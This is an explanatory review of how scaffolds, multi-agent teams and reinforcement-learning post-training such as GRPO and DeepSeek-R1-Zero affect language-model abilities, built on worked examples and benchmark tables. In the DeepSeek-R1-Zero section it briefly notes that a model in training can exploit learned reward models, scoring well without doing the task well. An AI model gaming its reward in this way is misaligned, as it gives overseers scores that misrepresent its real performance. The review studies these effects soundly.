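Dividing work among several agents adds computation, even though the same model does all the work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a setup in which a lead agent creates teammates, assigns them tasks and exchanges messages with them while they all edit one copy of the code. With eight hours per task on ProgramBench, teams produced a nearly complete program in 30.0% of runs, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. The comparison holds the hours fixed but not the total computation, and DeepSeek-AI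 had trained the model to delegate. The gain therefore comes from some mixture of more computation, better organisation and training.

### A search too deep for one pass

Gai and colleagues prove that a scaffold can add ability in a strict sense. Their example uses a graph, which is a set of points, some of them joined by one-way arrows. The task is to decide whether a path leads from a starting point s to a target t.

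The model answers only one kind of question, "is there an arrow from u to v?", which it can look up in the description of the graph. The scaffold keeps a visited set, the points it has reached so far, and a frontier, the points it reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about an arrow from every frontier point to every unvisited point. Newly reached points join the visited set and become the next frontier. When the frontier is empty, the scaffold answers "yes" if t is in the visited set and "no" otherwise.

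Take five points, s, a, b, c and t, with arrows s→a, a→b, b→t and c→t:

| Round | Frontier | Unvisited points checked | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | a, b, c, t | a |
| 2 | a | b, c, t | b |
| 3 | b | c, t | t |
| 4 | t | c | none |

The scaffold reaches t after ten queries and correctly answers "yes". Without the arrow a→b, the frontier would be empty after round 2 and the answer would be "no". Each point joins the frontier at most once, so a graph of N points needs at most N² queries. The scaffold needs to store only about three bits per point.

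Now suppose that a model has to answer the whole question itself, given the full graph. With a fixed number of layers and the usual limits on numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, where the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input and a gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. Path-finding is in another class, NL, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory if it always guesses right when it has a choice. To find a path, the computer starts at s, repeatedly guesses which arrow to follow, and stores little more than its current position. Path-finding is also as hard as any problem in NL, because every other NL problem can be translated into it very simply. So if a TC⁰ circuit could always find paths, TC⁰ would contain all of NL.

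The theorem assumes that some problems of the guess-and-walk kind cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, even with many gates working at once. Under this assumption, the scaffold solves path-finding on every graph using only arrow lookups, while no model with a fixed number of layers can do so in one pass.

A short chain of thought does not take the model beyond TC⁰. Gai and colleagues allow the model c · log₂(n + 1) tokens of reasoning, rounded up, where n is the length of the input and c is any fixed whole number. So few tokens permit only a polynomial number of reasoning texts, and a circuit could check all of them in parallel with two more layers.

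Complexity theorists widely believe the assumption about NL and TC⁰, but they have not proved it and could be wrong. They had relied on a different assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, since 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that this hypothesis is false. The proof does not affect the assumption about NL and TC⁰.

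A more important limitation for real agents is that the theorem is a worst-case result about graphs that grow without limit. A model with a fixed number of layers must fail on some sufficiently large graphs, but the theorem gives no estimate of how large or how many, and the model could be right on nearly every graph that comes up in practice. The theorem also allows the model only a very short chain of thought. A graph of 1,000 points takes about a million bits to describe, which allows 20 tokens if c is 1, and each doubling of the input adds only one more. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and with a long enough chain of thought a model can carry out the search itself by writing down the frontier and the visited set. Finally, the model in this example only looks up arrows, which a line of ordinary code could do just as well. The theorem shows that a scaffold can add ability,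 but not that scaffolds around strong models usually do.

### Can a model learn to do the scaffold's work?

Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could replace the scaffold. They used a model with the scaffold as the teacher and recorded its runs, including each decision to search further or turn back. They then trained a student model to reproduce these records and tested it without the scaffold.

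In the smallest experiments, the models had 0.68 million parameters. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, played on a five-by-five grid. The scaffold kept a queue of board positions, explored the most promising first, and considered only the two moves that the model rated most likely. The model with this scaffold, which served as the teacher, solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions. Students of the same size performed about as well as the original model if they started from it, and worse if they trained from scratch. More records, longer training and different mixtures of puzzles did not bring the students up to the teacher's level.

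Another scaffold used backtracking. A verifier estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly before and after each step, and the more a step lowered that chance, the more likely the scaffold was to undo it. If a step cut the chance from 60% to 30%, the scaffold undid it about half the time. Same-size students again fell short of the teacher, but in one version, part of the gap may exist because the student learned from a noisier teacher than the one it had to match. The verifier estimated each chance from a single trial completion when producing the training records and from 1,000 when testing the teacher.

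The gap narrowed when Gai and colleagues made the student more capable relative to the job:

- **Larger students.** On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher. The gap to the queue-based teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed.
- **A simpler scaffold.** On a task of writing correctly nested brackets, the new scaffold just deleted the last four symbols whenever a verifier flagged an error. A same-size student reached 97.0% on familiar strings, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect verifier. On strings with a different mix of brackets, the best student managed 68% and that teacher 87%.
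- **Longer chains of thought.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the scaffold. With 18 steps it did much worse, which suggests that it could do one operation in its head but not two.

The test closest to ordinary use was competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B. In the largest version of the scaffold, the model wrote 64 solutions and merged them in groups of four, for 85 calls in all. It solved 43.6% of the problems. The original model solved about 31% with one attempt, and a student trained to imitate the whole process in a single response levelled off near 36%. On 500 test problems, the gap between scaffold and student is about two and a half standard errors. Training more of the student's parameters added only 2.2 points, but a 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than the scaffolded 1.7B model.

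These results fit the theory but do not confirm it. A 4-billion-parameter model is better at mathematics to begin with, so it may have won without learning the scaffold's method. Gai and colleagues also ran Qwen with its long reasoning mode switched off, although the theory suggests that longer reasoning would help. This scaffold had no outside checker, so every idea in the final answer came from the model. For many of the additional problems the scaffold solved, at least one of the 64 solutions was probably already right. If so, the scaffold mostly made existing ability more reliable, using 85 times as many calls.

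QED-Nano, already trained with reinforcement learning, showed no clear gain from scaffolds of five to seven calls. Only the 40-call scaffold helped. Each result comes from a single run, but a well-trained model may need a large scaffold to benefit.

### A loop around an unreliable model

The path-finding scaffold adds ability because the model never gets a lookup wrong. If the model wrongly reported an arrow for 1% of the pairs of points that have none, each point in a graph of 1,000 would seem to have about ten extra arrows leaving it. The search would then spread to nearly every point and answer "yes" almost regardless of the true graph, making the scaffold useless.

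AutoGPT, an early scaffold released in spring 2023, gave a language model a goal and let it plan and act in a loop with little human help. McAteer argues that AutoGPT and its contemporary BabyAGI required far more than their models could deliver, and that a loop makes errors worse when the model is below some level of reliability, because mistakes compound from step to step. McAteer gives no measured success rate for AutoGPT, but cites a test by the research lab Answer.AI in which the first version of Devin, a later autonomous coding agent, succeeded on about 15% of tasks. Claude Code, released in February 2025, used a similar loop and quickly became popular. Both models and scaffolds had improved by then, so this history doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show that a loop alone was not enough.

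McAteer also claims that a loop adds no capability to a model. The path-finding theorem contradicts this in general, but the claim seems about right for AutoGPT, because the model's errors accumulated before the extra steps could help.

### Do models absorb their scaffolds?

McAteer claims more broadly that models keep absorbing their scaffolds into their weights, and that engineers then delete the parts that are no longer needed. This could mean that a model learns to work well inside a scaffold or that it learns to do without one. The evidence is much better for the first.

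Xu and colleagues built Polar to train models inside existing scaffolds. It sits between scaffold and model, records every token the model generates along with its probability, and returns the reply in the format the scaffold expects. The scaffold itself runs unmodified, and unit tests supply the reward. Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four scaffolds, using 293 software issues and 16 attempts per issue, and tested each copy in the scaffold it had trained in:

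| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Most of the large gain in Codex probably came from the model learning to use Codex rather than getting better at programming. The model could already solve a third of the issues outside Codex, and 293 issues is a small number to learn programming from. Even after training, the copy trained in Codex scored lower than the untrained model did in Qwen Code. On 500 test issues, the gain in Qwen Code could easily be chance, and the gain in Claude Code is not clearly larger than chance would produce.

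Polar and *LEGO-RL* (2026), a similar system, train the model only on tokens it wrote. The model therefore practises acting inside the scaffold but not doing what the scaffold does.

Kim and colleagues found that, with one training method, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the list of usable tools and the fuller descriptions did about as well on the household tasks as models trained with them. It had apparently learned the information in those hints. But when the researchers renamed and regrouped the tools without changing their functions, this model's success rate fell by 47.8 points, and 81% of its commands were invalid. A model trained with the fullest hints lost 17.3 points. Adding the hints only after training recovered little of their benefit. The models were small, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one game.

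Training in many scaffolds may make what a model learns less brittle. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several versions of Claude Code and in OpenCode, Pi and its own scaffold, among others. The finished model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, across eight scaffold configurations. It did best in the bare-bones mini-SWE-agent. This may be because training had made the more elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, but DeepSeek-AI also did much of the training in a minimal mode of its own scaffold, which may have favoured simple ones.

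Training can therefore build tool formats and good working habits into the weights. A long search is harder to build in, because a single forward pass has a limited number of layers. A reasoning model can search in its chain of thought instead, but it still needs the many steps that the scaffold used to provide.

### When the ability belongs to the whole system

If a scaffold only removes an obstacle, it is reasonable to credit the model with the result. Qwen3.5-4B did not become a worse programmer when Xu and colleagues moved it to Codex. If the scaffold searches, stores more than the model can hold, or checks answers against outside knowledge, the ability belongs to the model and scaffold together, and the model's score without the scaffold would be misleading.

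Most agents combine both kinds of help. Even the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, but in Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance, but its deficit in Pi is too large to be explained that way. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate the model, the scaffold and the task together.

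The distinction between revealing ability and adding it is weakest for agents that can write and run programs. Such a model does not need anyone to build a path-finding scaffold, because it can write and run a short search program itself. The search still runs outside the model, but the model initiates it. For these agents, a statement about what the model can do means little unless it specifies the tools and the number of calls allowed.

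## How does reinforcement-learning post-training produce a jump, and how large is it?

Post-training, unlike a new scaffold, changes the model's weights. One form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has raised some scores by more than 60 points without making the model larger. How impressive those gains are depends a good deal on how well researchers prompted the model before training it.

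### Learning from a group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for this kind of training. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward a half-written answer will earn. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question instead of using a second model.

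The model first writes a group of attempts, and a checker gives each one a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then computes each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Finally, the software adjusts the weights to make every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one. Two safeguards limit the change. One removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by a set fraction, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

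Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A success counts for more when it is rare:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
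| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) The model learns only from questions that it solves in some attempts but not all.

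This can make gains from reinforcement learning arrive suddenly. On the 20-step task from earlier, where any mistake means failure, a model that gets 80% of steps right would succeed at least once in only 9% of its groups of eight attempts. At 90% per step, that rises to about 65%. A moderately better starting model gets a useful signal seven times as often, and each improvement during training makes later groups more informative. At 50% per step, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success, so training would effectively never start.

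Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer. But correct answers to easier questions can be enough. In one of their experiments, training a small model only on grade-school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on harder mathematics. Researchers have also looked for ways to use failed attempts. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes MulFeRL, a method that gives the model feedback on a group of them and has it try again.

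### From answers to actions

When GRPO trains an agent, each attempt is a whole run. *BRIDGE* (2026) writes a run as a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, ending in a final a, where each a is text the model wrote and each o is what a tool returned. Suppose an agent attempts a bug fix in eight runs, and two of its patches pass the unit tests. The two successful runs each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, as before.

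As in Polar, the software applies these numbers only to the tokens the model wrote. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this restriction to a system called Search-R1. Without the restriction, training would push the model to predict the environment's replies when it should be learning which actions to take.

*Self-Credit* (2026) explains that the basic method gives every token the model wrote in a run the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces pointless commands in a successful run, and discourages a correct diagnosis of a bug if the run later failed because of a typo. *ProAS* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of GRPO for agents. The errors partly cancel over many runs, because useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, but collecting long runs takes a lot of compute. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement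 Learning for LLMs* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder across 20,000 environments running in parallel.

Even this crude signal can train a capable agent. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an agent that solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified after a first round of fine-tuning and more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. In the later stage of training, its runs grew longer and more of them ended with a submitted patch.

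Training on a stronger model's output can also produce a jump of this kind. The same work lists two agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that were trained this way. One rose from 7.0% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the other from 14.3% to 40.2%. A large gain after post-training therefore isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning caused it.

### GPT-4 before reasoning models

In March 2024, METR published one of the few direct comparisons between a frontier base model and its post-trained versions on agent tasks. The comparison used 195 tasks in 12 families, including fixing servers, building small web services, simple cybersecurity exercises and hard science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need.

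METR first compared models in a simple scaffold that had only a command line and Python. The GPT-4 base model, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points). The June 2023 release of GPT-4, after OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30% (±6). That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in METR's best scaffold.

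METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and structuring the model's reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

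The 25-point estimate of the gain from post-training may be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a better prompt might have brought out more of its ability. METR also chose tasks partly because it expected their difficulty to suit its agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in them. This selection could exaggerate the differences between agents near that level.

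The 8-point gain from METR's own work may understate what was possible. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which did not offer reinforcement learning. METR also left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and METR suspected that OpenAI had optimised less for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy gains there. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight in the score, so the results are weaker evidence about long stretches of independent work.

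METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The study predates reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, and the first of which, OpenAI's o1, came out later in 2024. The large gains that followed in mathematics and science weaken METR's conclusion, because they came from a kind of post-training METR had not tried. The study also measured all of OpenAI's post-training together, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

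### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

GRPO produced only a modest gain at first. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and a learned reward model scored its answers.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm on a much larger scale. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions. Their prompt specified only that the model write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. They used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the required format. They avoided learned reward models because a model in training can find ways to score well on them without doing the task well.

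At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or some $202,000 at the rental price Guo and colleagues assume. Training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

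The gain of 62 points looks smaller next to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model with more conventional post-training:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
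| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had trained it partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model. Still, the table shows that the jump was narrow. R1-Zero did far better than V3 on problems with short, checkable answers but hardly better at fixing real software. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because testing a fix takes a long time. Even the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. R1-Zero was a jump in reasoning, but developers still had to extend the method to agents.

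R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", which became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues also described an "aha moment" in which the model stopped partway through a solution to reconsider it.

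Some of the suddenness probably came from a change the researchers made at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum response length. Accuracy and response length both jumped. The spikes in the use of "wait" began at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to them too.

Longer responses also don't always indicate better reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual version of GRPO divides each attempt's update by its length. A 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token one gets, so training favours long wrong answers. When they removed this division and the one by the standard deviation, a small model reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. Guo and colleagues write their formula for whole responses, without dividing by length, so it is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

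### Were the new behaviours already in the base model?

GRPO can only reinforce text that the model has produced, so a habit such as checking an answer has to appear at least occasionally before training can make it common. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found a fair number of self-reflections, including uses of "wait" and "aha". Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, but responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

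Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data contained a substantial amount of reasoning and included some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to peer review by clarifying what data it had used and describing the model in less human terms.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning started from a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases the model still almost never used it. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

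The word usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage, the word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pretraining stage. The rate rose to 4.03 after a later stage that included examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues ran a different reinforcement-learning recipe for 400 steps from the same base model, and it did not increase the rate.

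Reinforcement learning can also improve how a model uses a habit it already had. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions and had OLMo-3 continue them. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences of the error in 47.1% of cases before reinforcement learning and 73.7% afterwards. In solutions without an error, the rate rose much less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. Training apparently made the model better at detecting mistakes, as well as more likely to write "wait" in general.

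Given these results, a model's use of "wait" is weak evidence that reinforcement learning has produced a new way of reasoning. The results don't show whether this training creates new abilities, since a model can reflect without using any particular word. Kou and colleagues also studied models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on English mathematics, so larger training runs could behave differently.

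The size of the gain is open to question too, because base models are sensitive to the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems with several prompt formats and no further training:

| Prompt format | Accuracy before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6% |
| The template used for R1-Zero | 0.0% |

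Kou and colleagues report that GRPO raised the same model from 16.9% to 76.0%, a gain of 59 points. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the model before GRPO by giving it only the question, and the gain over that baseline is 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two teams sampled answers differently, but much of the apparent jump seems to come from overcoming a prompt that suited the model badly. The median gain of 42.9 points probably includes some of the same effect.

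Good prompting does not explain every gain. Qwen did best without a template, whereas other base models needed one to answer questions at all. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained it on questions joined to their answers, which would explain the difference. A small Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning until the researchers pretrained it further on mathematics, which suggests that the size of the jump depends heavily on what the base model has already learned.

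### How much pretraining would the gain be worth?

A 20-point gain is harder to achieve on some benchmarks than on others. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI put the early reasoning models on a common scale by estimating their compute-equivalent gain. It concluded that reasoning training, together with the longer thinking it made possible, improved results on selected benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

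Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model such as o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, matching o1 at its high reasoning setting would take about 9 times the compute used for GPT-4o.

The estimated size of the jump depends on the slope of the curve relating compute to accuracy. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 73% would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If the curve were half as steep, the same rise would be equivalent to a 100-fold increase. Epoch AI had only a few models to fit each curve to, and its estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor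 of 100, with a central value of about 10.

The method also assumes that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model. If o1 started from a better one, the estimate wrongly counts that advantage as a gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks this assumption is probably right, but is less sure about o3, which may have been built on GPT-4.1. For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Newer GPT models also benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the method overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the gain from reasoning.

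Part of the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could estimate the effects of the additional training and the extended thinking separately. They contributed about equally, so if the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about 3. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens Claude 3.7 wrote by 10 to 20, so much of the improvement requires extra compute each time the model runs. Epoch AI thinks the additional training most likely added less than 20% to the compute used to train the model.

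The three benchmarks behind the main estimate are GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and a mock version of AIME. Epoch AI chose them because they had the most data, but they also have short, easily checked answers, the kind of problem on which reasoning training works best. Scores rose by more than 5 points on most benchmarks in its wider collection, while about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better than non-reasoning models at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken.

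None of the three tests requires a model to use tools or carry out a long series of actions. A tenfold gain on them could therefore come with a much smaller gain in agency, as it did for R1-Zero on software issues. It could also come with a larger one if better reasoning prevents errors that would otherwise compound.

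## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

GRPO reinforces only answers that the model has already produced, so training might not give the model any new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the most influential support for this view. In it, Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues inferred that current training mainly helps a model find reasoning paths it already had, and that the range of problems it can solve stays the same or even shrinks.

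### What the crossing curves show

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same pattern in newer models. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, then had all four models attempt 120 AIME problems 512 times each. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer:

| Attempts per problem | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
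|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

One attempt by the trained 4B model is about as likely to succeed as four by its base model. At 64 attempts, the base model needs only twice as many to match the trained model, and at 256 the two perform equally well. Changing the trained model's sampling temperature did not restore its advantage. The base model's success rate is rising faster at 256 attempts, so it would probably lead at 512.

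Wang and colleagues explain that such curves can cross because training may push the success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes the rates to 90% and 0.1%, the average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but the average with 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

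Crossing curves therefore show that training made some correct answers rarer. They can't rule out that it also made new ones available, because losses on some problems can offset gains on others. Two models that tie at 256 attempts may solve somewhat different sets of problems.

### Matching a trained model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing best answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should give the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete response with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for that response and α is 4. This makes likely responses much more likely and nearly eliminates unlikely ones.

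Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. A has only one continuation, while B splits evenly into two, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Power sampling with α = 4 picks the answer starting with A 61% of the time. Sharpening the first token by the same amount picks B 84% of the time, because it doesn't account for B's later split.

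Calculating p^α for every possible response is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that position, and accepts the new version x′ over the old version x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such revisions, it moves on to the next block. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the answer is right.

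For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and beats GRPO on code. But lowering the temperature alone recovers 67% of the MATH500 gain, which means much of the apparent effect of training came from sampling the base model badly. Karan and Du's largest margin over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence of what good training adds, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

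On harder problems, power sampling is a much worse substitute for training. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on MATH-500 with three base models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME, it did not consistently beat always choosing the most likely token. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues had already lowered the temperature in their baseline. The trained models also differ, with Karan and Du's GRPO model writing about 670 tokens per MATH-500 answer and Zhang and colleagues' model writing about 6,500 per AIME answer.

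Long answers are hard for this kind of sampler. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The number of tokens it generates, relative to ordinary sampling, also grows in proportion to answer length. Karan and Du estimate 8.84 times as many tokens for their MATH500 answers, and the same formula gives about 85 times as many for an answer of 6,500 tokens. On AIME, this method of sharpening did not reproduce the gain with a practical amount of computation, though perfect sampling from p^α might do better.

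In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the model from before reinforcement learning, it solved all 29 at least once.

This is good evidence that training made existing ability more reliable on those problems, but the problems were not close to the limit of what the model could do. The base model solved them on an average of 23.5% of attempts. A model will often fail a problem like that on a single try, so selecting problems the base model had just missed was likely to include many it could sometimes solve. The result has little bearing on problems that a base model fails hundreds of times.

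Du and colleagues also show that much of a gain can come from formatting. They graded a separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a strict grader that required the right answer inside the required markers and a lenient one that accepted the right answer in any format. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, which on its own would look like a tripling of mathematical ability, but it raised the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding a few internal directions that training had strengthened, mostly related to layout and arithmetic symbols, gave the untrained model about the same improvement.

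Worked examples in the prompt can also bring out existing ability. In a further test by Du and colleagues, adding examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, which was 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which brought it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only 36% of the gain from training, which brought it to 61.4%. The rest of the gain on MATH-500 could be new ability, or existing ability that these examples failed to elicit.

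### Longer training, teachers and combined skills

Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that the result reflects ordinary training recipes rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites ProRL (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the boundary. It also proposes a recipe for problems where GRPO learns nothing because every attempt in the group fails.

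The researchers first have the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. They then pick 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten that it solves only after many attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it, and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Finally, they run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the cycle three times, measuring the limit again each time.

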